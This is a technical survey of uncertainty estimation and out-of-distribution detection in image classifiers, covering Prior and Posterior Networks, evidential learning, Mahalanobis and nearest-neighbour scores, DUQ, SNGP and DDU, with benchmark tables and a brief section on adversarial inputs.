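The methods below try to make the precision meaningful. They differ mainly in how they get the network to assign low precision to unfamiliar images.

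### Prior Networks learn from outliers

Malinin and Gales answered this question directly in 2018 by showing the network unfamiliar images during training. Their *Prior Networks* learn to predict a sharp Dirichlet distribution for familiar images and a flat one for outliers:

L = E_familiar KL[Dir(α̂) ‖ Dir(α(x))] + E_outlier KL[Dir(1, ..., 1) ‖ Dir(α(x))]

The target α̂ puts nearly all its weight on the correct class. The engineer chooses its precision, which was 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST. The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-100, and those for MNIST were generated with a simple statistical model.

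Malinin and Gales also proposed a third category of uncertainty. They write the prediction as

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

where D is the training data and θ stands for the network's weights. The first factor carries data uncertainty and the last carries uncertainty about the weights. The middle one carries *distributional uncertainty*, which comes from a mismatch between the test input and the training data. They separate it because it calls for its own remedy, collecting examples of the new kind. In practice they use a single set of weights, so the last factor drops out and all the spread counts as distributional. Under the broader definition of model uncertainty used so far, distributional uncertainty is a part of it.

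The table gives the AUROC of several scores on CIFAR-10. The "errors" column shows how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones, and the other columns show how well it detected unfamiliar images. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network and score | Errors | House numbers | LSUN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum probability | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.898 | 0.875 |
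| Prior Network, maximum probability | 0.922 | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| Prior Network, total uncertainty | 0.921 | 0.982 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 0.921 | 0.982 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

Within the Prior Network, maximum probability was best for finding errors and differential entropy for finding unfamiliar images. But on unfamiliar images, differential entropy had an AUROC at most 0.004 higher than maximum probability, while Prior Network training raised the AUROC of maximum probability by 0.046 to 0.080. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on outliers, which outlier exposure also does, and very little from the second-order score.

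Malinin and Gales attribute the small differences to the clarity of the images, and they tested this by adding heavy noise to MNIST in both training and testing. The unfamiliar images were handwritten characters from other alphabets. With the noise, the AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584, while that of the Prior Network's differential entropy fell only from 1.000 to 0.998. This is the paper's clearest evidence for a second-order score, but the AUROC of the Prior Network's mutual information, which is also a second-order score, fell to 0.223, far worse than chance.

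### Why ambiguous images confused the first Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales's next paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), gives the likely reason. It shows that the original loss sets the wrong target when the classes overlap. Suppose people label an ambiguous image "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. With a typical setting, the targets are Dirichlet distributions with parameters (101, 1) for one label and (1, 101) for the other. The loss is lowest for a single Dirichlet distribution that covers both corners, with parameters of about (0.21, 0.21).

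This is close to the last row of the first table. The ambiguous familiar image gets a mutual information of 0.46 nats, while an outlier that the network has learned to treat as unfamiliar gets 0.19. Mutual information therefore ranks the two in the wrong order, but differential entropy ranks them correctly. If noise had the same effect on MNIST, it would explain both the 0.223 and the 0.998.

Swapping the two distributions inside the KL divergence fixes this. The loss then averages the target parameters instead of the target densities, so the ambiguous image gets parameters (51, 51), which give a sharp peak at 0.5. On a synthetic problem with three overlapping classes, the original loss made mutual information higher along the class boundaries than outside the training data. The swapped loss made mutual information low among the training data and high outside.

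The swapped loss also lowered the classification error rate on CIFAR-10, from 14.7% with the original loss to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. The 2018 network had avoided the original loss's higher error rate with an extra cross-entropy term. Using mutual information, the new Prior Network detected Tiny ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.903 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

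Detection depends heavily on the choice of outliers. When Malinin and Gales trained a network on CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, it detected LSUN scenes perfectly, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.578. The ensemble, which was trained without outliers, scored 0.765. Malinin and Gales attribute the network's low score partly to the outliers and partly to the classifier, which misclassified more than a quarter of its own test images.

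### Two ways to train without outliers

Murat Sensoy and colleagues proposed the original evidential deep learning in 2018. As Ulmer and colleagues describe it, the network predicts a non-negative amount of *evidence* for each class and adds 1 to get the Dirichlet parameter. If the evidence for cat, dog and fox is 8, 1 and 0, the parameters are 9, 2 and 1, and the mean probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The *vacuity* is the number of classes divided by the precision, here 3/12 = 0.25, and it equals 1 when there is no evidence.

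The main part of the loss is the expected squared error. With y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, it is

Σ_c [(y_c − α_c/α_0)² + α_c(α_0 − α_c)/(α_0²(α_0 + 1))]

The first term of the loss compares the mean with the label. The second is the variance of the class probability, which falls as the precision rises, so it always rewards more evidence. A penalty based on the KL divergence from the flat distribution counteracts this. The loss has no term for unfamiliar images, so Sensoy and colleagues rely on the network producing little evidence when it finds no familiar patterns.

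*Posterior Networks*, which Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, calculate the evidence from the training data:

α_c = 1 + N_c · p(φ(x) | c)

N_c is the number of training images in class c, and p(φ(x) | c) is the density of those images at the feature vector φ(x). A *normalizing flow* estimates this density by transforming the features step by step into a normal distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a density of 0.02 gives a parameter of 1 + 5,000 × 0.02 = 101, and a density of 0.0001 gives 1.5. If an image's features lie far from every class, all the parameters approach 1 and the predicted distribution becomes flat.

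The loss is the expected log loss, ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y) for the correct class y, together with a term that rewards a spread-out distribution. A Posterior Network therefore needs no outliers for training, but how well it detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the quality of its features and density estimate. If the body of the network maps a fox to the same features as a cat, the model assigns the fox as much evidence as it would assign the cat.

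In their survey, Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this approach with petal measurements from three iris species. They compared 50 separately trained networks, 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout and one evidential network. For a flower whose measurements fell in an empty region roughly equidistant from the three species, the ensemble and dropout predictions still favoured two of them, while the evidential network's prediction was almost flat. This is only one flower in a two-dimensional problem, and they warn that ordinary training does not encourage this behaviour in Dirichlet networks.

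In another experiment, Corbière, Lafon and colleagues trained an evidential network without outliers on three clusters of points in a plane. Its mutual information *fell* with distance from the data instead of rising, because the network predicted larger Dirichlet parameters far from the class boundaries. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, logits can keep growing far from the data, and the precision grows with them.

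### Scoring both levels together

Corbière, Lafon and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition*, want a single score that catches both errors and unfamiliar images. Total uncertainty ignores the precision, while mutual information is low for an ambiguous image that has plenty of evidence. Their score, *KLoS*, measures how far the predicted distribution is from the one that training aims for:

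KLoS(x) = KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1, ..., τ, ..., 1)]

The target gives the predicted class the parameter τ = 1 + 1/λ and every other class 1, where λ is the weight of the penalty in the training loss. With λ = 0.01 and two classes, the target is (101, 1). These are the scores for five possible predictions:

| Predicted parameters | Mean for the top class | KLoS |
|---|---|---|
| (101, 1) | 0.99 | 0 |
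| (1001, 1) | 0.999 | 1.4 |
| (11, 1) | 0.92 | 6.0 |
| (51, 51) | 0.5 | 66.8 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 95.4 |

The KLoS score rises when the classes conflict and rises further when evidence is missing. It also rises when there is too much evidence, so it can flag some of the distant inputs that mutual information misses. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a husky and a drawing of one both had a maximum probability of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.97, but KLoS was 97.9 for the photograph and 104.7 for the drawing.

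If the network confidently predicts the wrong class, KLoS measures the distance from the wrong target and is low. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network, KLoSNet, to estimate the distance from the target for the *true* class. They tested it on CIFAR-10 without any outliers in training. The last column shows how well each score separated correct predictions from errors and unfamiliar images combined.

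| Score | Errors | Tiny ImageNet | Errors and Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.876 | 0.803 | 0.852 |
| Mutual information | 0.841 | 0.806 | 0.834 |
| Differential entropy | 0.868 | 0.827 | 0.858 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.902 |
| KLoSNet | 0.925 | 0.866 | 0.912 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. It nearly matched KLoSNet on unfamiliar images and was slightly better on LSUN (0.889 against 0.876). KLoSNet's largest advantage was on STL-10 (0.677 against 0.634), but nine of the ten STL-10 classes are also in CIFAR-10, so STL-10 mostly tests covariate shift.

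A network that outputs a second-order distribution does not necessarily give a useful second-order signal. In networks trained without outliers, mutual information detected Tiny ImageNet hardly better than maximum probability did. Corbière and colleagues then trained networks with the swapped loss and different outliers. The AUROC of mutual information on Tiny ImageNet rose from 0.806 without outliers to 0.926 with CIFAR-100 and 0.829 with LSUN, but fell to 0.785 with house numbers.

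### What a label can teach about second-order uncertainty

A network can learn first-order predictions from labels because a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true class probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) found in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the losses for Dirichlet networks do not similarly give the best expected score to a second-order distribution that accurately represents the network's uncertainty about those probabilities.

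Without a penalty, the loss is the average of an ordinary loss ℓ over the second-order distribution Q. The log loss and the Brier loss are convex, so by Jensen's inequality

ℓ(mean of Q, y) ≤ average of ℓ(π, y) over Q

Replacing Q with a single point at its mean can therefore never raise the loss, so the best prediction is always completely certain about the class probabilities, however little data there is. If a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, the best prediction puts all its probability on a 0.7 chance of heads, and if the only toss lands heads, it puts all its probability on a chance of 1.

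Adding λ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution prevents this collapse, but then λ determines the answer. For the log loss and a coin or class with observed frequencies p_c, the loss is smallest when the density of Q is proportional to

exp((1/λ) Σ_c p_c log π_c) = Π_c π_c^(p_c/λ)

This is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + p_c/λ, so its precision is K + 1/λ. If λ is 0.01 and half the coin tosses are heads, the best prediction is (51, 51) after both ten tosses and 100,000. Bayes' rule would give (6, 6) after ten tosses and (50,001, 50,001) after 100,000. The engineer therefore sets the network's second-order uncertainty about its training data by choosing λ.

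Bengs and colleagues prove the general version. If λ is small enough, the learner is certain from the start, and if λ is large enough, it never becomes certain. Their theorems leave open whether some values in between work well, but by the formula above, none do for the log loss.

Their simulation is less convincing. They report that uncertainty remained too high for large λ even with many tosses, but in their results it fell steadily as the number of tosses grew. The values depend almost entirely on the ratio of tosses to λ. For a fair coin, the entropy was 6.53 bits both for 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and for 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. A single penalty on the whole dataset would be expected to produce this pattern, but the theorems concern a penalty on every example.

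A single penalty would be the right fix for a coin, because it makes the precision grow with the number of tosses. It is harder to apply to photographs, because each one usually appears once, with one label, and the precision has to depend on how much the labels of similar photographs count as evidence. Posterior Networks set that amount explicitly with their density estimate. Bengs and colleagues consider reducing λ as data accumulate, but object that something outside the learner would still control its uncertainty.

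### Whether any loss could work

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), the same team extended the argument to losses that nobody has proposed yet. Let L(Q̂, y) be any loss for reporting the second-order distribution Q̂ when the label turns out to be y. A learner whose actual belief is Q expects the loss

Σ_y q̄(y) · L(Q̂, y)

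where q̄ is the mean of Q. Only the mean of the belief appears in this formula. Take one learner who knows that a coin is fair and another who knows nothing about it. Both expect heads half the time, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both of them. Whichever report is best for one is best for the other, and no loss can make honesty the only best answer for both.

Bengs and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the predictions and the training data. A second-order prediction is a distribution over class probabilities, but a label is a single draw from the true class probabilities. Data that matched the prediction would be a sample of different true probabilities for the same input, which cannot exist because those probabilities are fixed. They conclude that second-order learning must be Bayesian and depend on a prior.

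Their formal theorem goes further than this argument supports. It states that under either of two conditions on the loss, an honest report cannot even tie for best. The Brier loss of the mean prediction is a counterexample for two classes. It meets the first condition, but an honest report ties for best with every other report that has the same mean. The narrower conclusion, that labels cannot be used to single out the honest report, holds for every loss and is enough to undermine the usual training.

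This relies on each label being scored separately. Two tosses of the same coin give more information than one, because they match with probability 1/2 if the coin is known to be fair but with probability 2/3 if every bias is equally likely. A loss that scored pairs of labels for the same image could therefore distinguish the two learners, although most datasets have only one label per image.

### Later tests and repairs

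Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compare evidential predictions with a reference distribution that represents the right amount of model uncertainty. They distinguish two kinds of loss. An "inner" loss scores only the mean prediction, so second-order distributions with the same mean score equally well. An "outer" loss averages the loss over the second-order distribution and, without a penalty, is minimized when that distribution collapses to a single point. They prove that when a penalty is added, for any source of data, there is some penalty weight λ for which the learned distribution differs from the reference.

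Shen and colleagues (2024) review these theorems alongside their own analysis in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They argue that evidential networks can do well on practical tasks even though their uncertainty estimates are poor, and that the networks behave more like energy-based OOD detectors.

This is compatible with the good detection results, because a detector can rank images correctly by precision even when every individual precision is arbitrary. The theorems concern what a network can learn from labels on familiar data. They do not rule out learning the difference from outliers, as Prior Networks do, or calculating it from density, as Posterior Networks do. In those cases, however, a good AUROC is evidence about the outliers or the density estimate, not evidence that the network represents its own uncertainty accurately. Bengs and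 colleagues similarly accept in their 2022 paper that most published results are good, but say the reasons are not always clear.

One solution is to train the network on samples of class distributions, which ordinary labels don't provide. In 2020, Andrey Malinin and colleagues proposed *ensemble distribution distillation*, which uses an ensemble to produce several first-order predictions for each training image and trains a single network to predict the Dirichlet distribution that best fits them. Malinin and Gales had already noted that their original KL loss would be appropriate with such samples. The single network takes little compute to run, but the ensemble must be trained first, and the network is trained to reproduce any confident agreement among the ensemble's members.

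Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on measuring and checking second-order predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses the loss-based measures described earlier, which help in choosing a score but do not make the second-order distribution trustworthy. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) concerns the *epistemic calibration* of second-order classifiers, meaning whether their estimates of model uncertainty can be trusted. Such checks face the same shortage of data, because nobody observes the true class probabilities for a real photograph.

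### Deliberately altered inputs

An *adversarial* input is one that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies it. Detecting such inputs is harder than detecting ordinary unfamiliar ones because the attacker can also try to keep the detection score normal. A Prior Network should make this more difficult. The attacker can keep a confidence score normal by controlling only the differences between logits, but a score that uses the whole Dirichlet distribution also depends on their overall level, so the attacker has to control that too.

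Malinin and Gales treated adversarial images as a special kind of outlier, training Prior Networks to predict the correct class for them but with low precision. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against stronger attacks that had full access to the network. Each attack was designed to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes without changing the rest of the prediction, and could change each pixel value by at most 30.

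Given enough steps, the attacks changed the predictions of both an ordinary network and one with standard adversarial training, and reduced the AUROC of the detection score to 0.5. Monte Carlo dropout was only slightly harder to defeat. The joint success rate combines fooling the classifier with evading the detector and cannot exceed 0.5. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, it was 0.25 for the Prior Network and 0.5 for the others. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks prepared on a separately trained copy of the network failed entirely.

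These results show that the attacks needed more computation, not that the Prior Networks were secure. The attacks targeted the class probabilities, while the detector used mutual information. Malinin and Gales tried targeting the whole Dirichlet distribution, but this was harder to optimise and produced weaker attacks, so they left those out of the main comparison. They also tested only one way of limiting the size of the changes to the inputs.

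Anna-Kathrin Kopetzki and colleagues examined Dirichlet models more broadly in 2021 and found that small deliberate changes to an input could make the uncertainty estimates unreliable. The estimates could then fail to identify errors, detect the attacks themselves or distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

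## Distance and density in the network's feature space

Posterior Networks convert the density of the training data around an image into a Dirichlet distribution. Other detectors use the density itself, or a distance to the training data, as the score, and they need only one network. Most of them work in *feature space*, the space of the feature vectors φ(x), because the distance between two images' raw pixels has little to do with what the images show.

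### Why low density can stand in for model uncertainty

Model uncertainty should be high for inputs unlike any in the training set, and should fall once similar examples are added. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that feature density tracks this uncertainty inversely, since adding examples to an empty region raises the density there. When they trained networks on growing shares of Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear and ambiguous digits, feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed about the same.

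Low density shows only that few training images lie near the bus in feature space. Unlike an ensemble's predictions, it doesn't show which labels are in dispute, because density is not a distribution over predictions.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give an argument for relying on distance anyway. The training data do not settle the right label for a distant input, so they look for the prediction with the smallest loss in the worst case. With two classes, predicting 0.9 and 0.1 gives a Brier loss of 0.02 if the favoured class is right and 1.62 if it is wrong. An even prediction gives 0.5 either way, which is the best worst case. Their ideal classifier therefore mixes its usual prediction with an even one:

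p(y | x) = f(x) · p_familiar(y | x) + (1 − f(x)) · 1/K

Here f(x) is the probability that x is familiar and K is the number of classes. An ordinary softmax layer does not estimate f(x), because its logits depend on the features' distance from the boundaries between classes, not their distance from the training data.

This argument is deliberately pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that an unfamiliar class may resemble a known one. A classifier with a "truck" class but no "pickup truck" class can sensibly favour "truck" for a pickup.

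The 2020 paper defines distance as the average squared distance to all training examples, which can make a point in an empty gap look more familiar than a point among the data. If half the training points lie at −3 and half at 3, the average is 18 for a new point at 3 but 9 for one at 0, in the gap. Practical detectors avoid this by giving most weight to the nearest classes or images.

### Mahalanobis distance

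Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from an ordinary trained classifier. They calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around the class means. The score is

M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The score is the negative of the squared *Mahalanobis distance* from the input's features to the nearest class mean. This distance measures a step in any direction relative to how much the training features vary in that direction.

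Suppose a network has two features. The mean for cats is (0, 0) and the mean for dogs is (8, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, four images give these values:

| Features | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0.9997 |
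| (2, 0) | 1 | 9 | 0.98 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 32 | 0.9997 |

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the cat mean in ordinary distance, but (0, 2) is much more unusual because cats hardly vary in the second feature. The probability of "cat" does not reflect this, since it is the same at (0, 2) as at the mean itself. Expanding the square shows why:

−½(φ − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − μ_c) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹φ − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

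The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear function of the features, which is what an ordinary final layer computes.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues use this connection to suggest that the features of a softmax classifier may be Gaussian, but the implication does not hold in reverse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the features of each class failed a standard normality test.

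The distance is a single number, and ambiguity can raise it somewhat, as at (4, 0). The original softmax output still provides a separate measure of ambiguity.

Lee and colleagues needed more than the plain distance for their best results. They added a pixel step like ODIN's, which changes the image slightly to raise M(x), and they combined distances from several layers using weights fitted on validation images. These are their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar data:

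| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With the pixel step | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and compare each new image directly with the training images. They scale every feature vector to length 1, then use the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image as the score. For CIFAR-10 they set k to 50, so a few stray training images cannot make an input look familiar. The method fits no distribution, but it must store a feature vector for every training image. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it adds one signal to the classifier's softmax output.

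On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.946 over five test sets, compared with 0.931 for energy and 0.865 for Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis score varied widely across the test sets. It beat the nearest-neighbour score on house numbers (0.978 against 0.955) but did far worse on Places365 scenes (0.696 against 0.899).

The training method mattered more than the choice between these scores. Sun and colleagues also trained the network with *supervised contrastive learning*, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes. This cut the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 29.2% to 11.1%.

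Sun and colleagues report that scaling every feature vector to length 1 is essential to their method's success. This scaling discards the vectors' original lengths, even though Pearce and colleagues had found that unfamiliar images often have shorter feature vectors.

### Feature collapse

All of these scores fail if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this *feature collapse*. Ordinary training does not prevent it, because a network can classify its training images well while ignoring everything that does not help separate the known classes.

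One remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. The *two-sided Lipschitz condition* requires positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in an input from moving its features far. The upper bound alone would not prevent collapse, because a network that gave every input identical features would satisfy it.

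Residual networks come closer to this condition than many other designs, because each block adds its input to its output: r(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor α, where α is below 1. By the triangle inequality,

(1 − α)‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖r(x₁) − r(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x₁ − x₂‖

The residual connection provides the lower bound, since g can cancel only part of the difference between the inputs. *Spectral normalisation* limits α by scaling down any weight matrix whose largest stretching factor exceeds a chosen value.

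This encourages the condition but does not guarantee it. If α is 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance by a factor of 1,024. For their Dirty-MNIST network, Mukhoti and colleagues found by cross-validation that a limit of 3 worked best, which is too high for the lower bound to apply. A CIFAR image also has 3,072 pixel values, while a ResNet-18 has only 512 final features, so no continuous function from one to the other can keep all possible inputs apart. The lower bound could therefore hold only for a smaller set of inputs, such as realistic photographs.

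### DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a set of class centroids in a method called *deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ). For each class, the network calculates

K_c = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where W_c is a learned matrix, e_c is the centroid, n is the centroid's number of dimensions and σ sets how quickly K_c falls with distance. The centroid is a running average of the transformed features of that class's training images. The class with the largest K_c is the prediction, and that largest value is also the certainty score. The values do not have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero for an unfamiliar image.

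To discourage feature collapse, the training loss includes the penalty

λ(‖∇_x Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

which is high when the output responds too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. On a two-dimensional test problem, penalising only strong responses worked much worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that they cannot fully explain the benefit, because the penalty does not affect directions at right angles to the gradient.

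DUQ gives one score for both kinds of uncertainty. If two centroids are 4 units apart and K_c is exp(−d²/2) at distance d, an ambiguous digit halfway between them has a K_c of 0.14 for both classes. A picture of a shirt 2 units from one centroid, on the side away from the other, also has a largest K_c of 0.14. The second-largest K_c would distinguish the two images, but DUQ's score does not use it.

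DUQ can also be hard to train. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Switching to spectral normalisation and starting from a pre-trained network solved the problem.

### SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues proposed the *Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process* (SNGP), which combines spectral normalisation with a new output layer. The layer approximates a *Gaussian process*, a model whose uncertainty about an input depends on how similar the input is to the training examples. The similarity of two feature vectors at distance d is exp(−d²/2), so it falls from 0.61 at d = 1 to 0.01 at d = 3.

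Comparing each new image with every training image would be slow. SNGP instead converts the features into D new ones,

Φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(b − Aφ(x))

where A and b are random numbers that stay fixed. The dot product of two such vectors approximates the similarity of the original features. The logit for class c is Φ(x) · β_c, where only β_c is learned in this layer. A Laplace approximation then gives the covariance Σ_c of β_c:

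Σ_c⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ic(1 − p_ic) Φ_iΦ_iᵀ

The sum runs over the training images, and p_ic is the predicted probability of class c for image i. The variance of the logit is Φ(x)ᵀΣ_cΦ(x).

Unlike ReLU features, SNGP's cosine features are bounded, so its logits cannot keep growing with distance from the data. When an image's features are far from all the training features, its logits have means near zero and high variance, and the averaged prediction gives each class nearly the same probability.

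The variance depends on the training images' predicted probabilities as well as their density, because each image is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. An image with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 and one with p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, so one ambiguous image reduces the variance about as much as 25 clear ones with similar features.

SNGP usually detects unfamiliar inputs by the entropy of its averaged prediction, so it also provides a single signal. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that splitting that signal into its components would require the covariance between the logits of different classes, which SNGP does not model.

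The 2022 SNGP paper shows why the method needs both spectral normalisation and the new output layer. On a two-dimensional problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the network with only spectral normalisation was still confident far from the data. With only the new output layer, it was still confident near a cluster of unfamiliar points, whose features had collapsed onto those of the training data. Only the network with both changes had low confidence away from the training data.

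### DDU and the mismatch between two objectives

Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU). They train a residual network with spectral normalisation and then fit one Gaussian to the features of each class:

q(φ) = Σ_c π_c N(φ; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the class's share of the training data, and each class has its own covariance matrix. DDU treats an image as unfamiliar if its density is lower than that of 99% of the training images. Otherwise, softmax entropy measures how ambiguous the image is. DDU computes both measures from one network, without Lee and colleagues' pixel step or features from several layers.

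The Gaussian mixture could also supply class probabilities, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that this is generally a poor choice. The logarithm of the mixture's joint density has two parts:

log q(φ, c) = log q(c | φ) + log q(φ)

The best class probabilities maximise the average of log q(c | φ), and the best density estimate maximises the average of log q(φ). Fitting a Gaussian to each class maximises the sum of these two averages, which generally does not maximise either one.

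For example, suppose half the training images are cats and half are dogs, and the network has one feature. The feature is near −20 for half the cats, near 0 for the other cats and near 2 for all the dogs. The mixture has one Gaussian per class, both with the same width.

In this example, the cats lie near −20 and 0, and the dogs lie near 2. Narrow Gaussians centred at 0 and 2 give good class probabilities and separate the classes at 1, but they give almost no density to the cats at −20. A good density estimate needs one Gaussian to cover −20 and the other to cover both 0 and 2, but then the cats near 0 get the same label as the dogs. Fitting each class separately centres the cat Gaussian at −10, where there are no cats, and puts the boundary at −4, so the cats near 0 are again mislabelled.

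DDU avoids this conflict by using the softmax layer only for class probabilities and the Gaussians only for density. Engineers can also recalibrate the softmax probabilities without changing the density score.

### DDU's original results and a 2026 retest

DDU matched or beat ensembles on several benchmarks when Mukhoti and colleagues introduced it in 2021. This table gives the AUROC of each score. The CIFAR-10 networks were Wide ResNets, with five in each ensemble, and the ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s, with three in the ensemble.

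| Score | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10: Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet: ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.507 |
| DDU density, one network | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.594 |
| Total uncertainty, ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.512 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.555 |

DDU had the best result on ImageNet-O, which is unusually hard for softmax scores, but 0.594 is still close to chance.

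Spectral normalisation contributed less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the density score for the CIFAR-10 networks fell by 0.018 on house numbers and by less than 0.005 on the other two sets. It mattered more for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where it raised the density score on Tiny ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831. Without it, density did worse there than softmax entropy, which scored 0.815.

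Residual connections may matter more. VGG-16, a network without them, had density scores of only 0.864 to 0.896 on the three CIFAR-10 tests, even with spectral normalisation. But VGG-16 also classified familiar images less accurately than the Wide ResNet, so the lower scores may not be due only to the missing residual connections.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes DUQ and DDU as producing high-quality estimates of model uncertainty from a single network. The benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026 gives a more mixed picture:

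| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not tested | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

DUQ and SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in every test. DDU did well on CIFAR-10, but on near-OOD data for ImageNet it was 0.096 below the ordinary network. One possible reason is that ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for each class over a ResNet-50's 2,048 final features. The ImageNet networks also started from ordinary pre-trained weights, which may have limited how much spectral normalisation could change their features.

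### When feature-based scores now do better

The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the network, the number of classes and how unfamiliar the data are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and a pre-trained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The training sets had 10 to 200 classes. They sorted the unfamiliar data into near, middle and far groups using CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text. In each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically tied for best.

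With VGG-13, the best scores on near data included energy, the maximum logit and *NNGuide*, which combines confidence with similarity to training images. On less familiar data, especially with many classes, the best scores still included NNGuide, along with two other geometric scores. These were *fDBD*, which uses the distance from an image's features to the decision boundaries, and *CTM*, which uses the angle between an image's features and those typical of a class.

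Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to how tightly the features cluster. In the VGG-13 trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the features of each class lay close to the class mean, and the means pointed in nearly the same directions as the final layer's weight vectors. The features of a familiar image therefore make a very small angle with their class mean, while those of an unfamiliar image tend to fall between classes.

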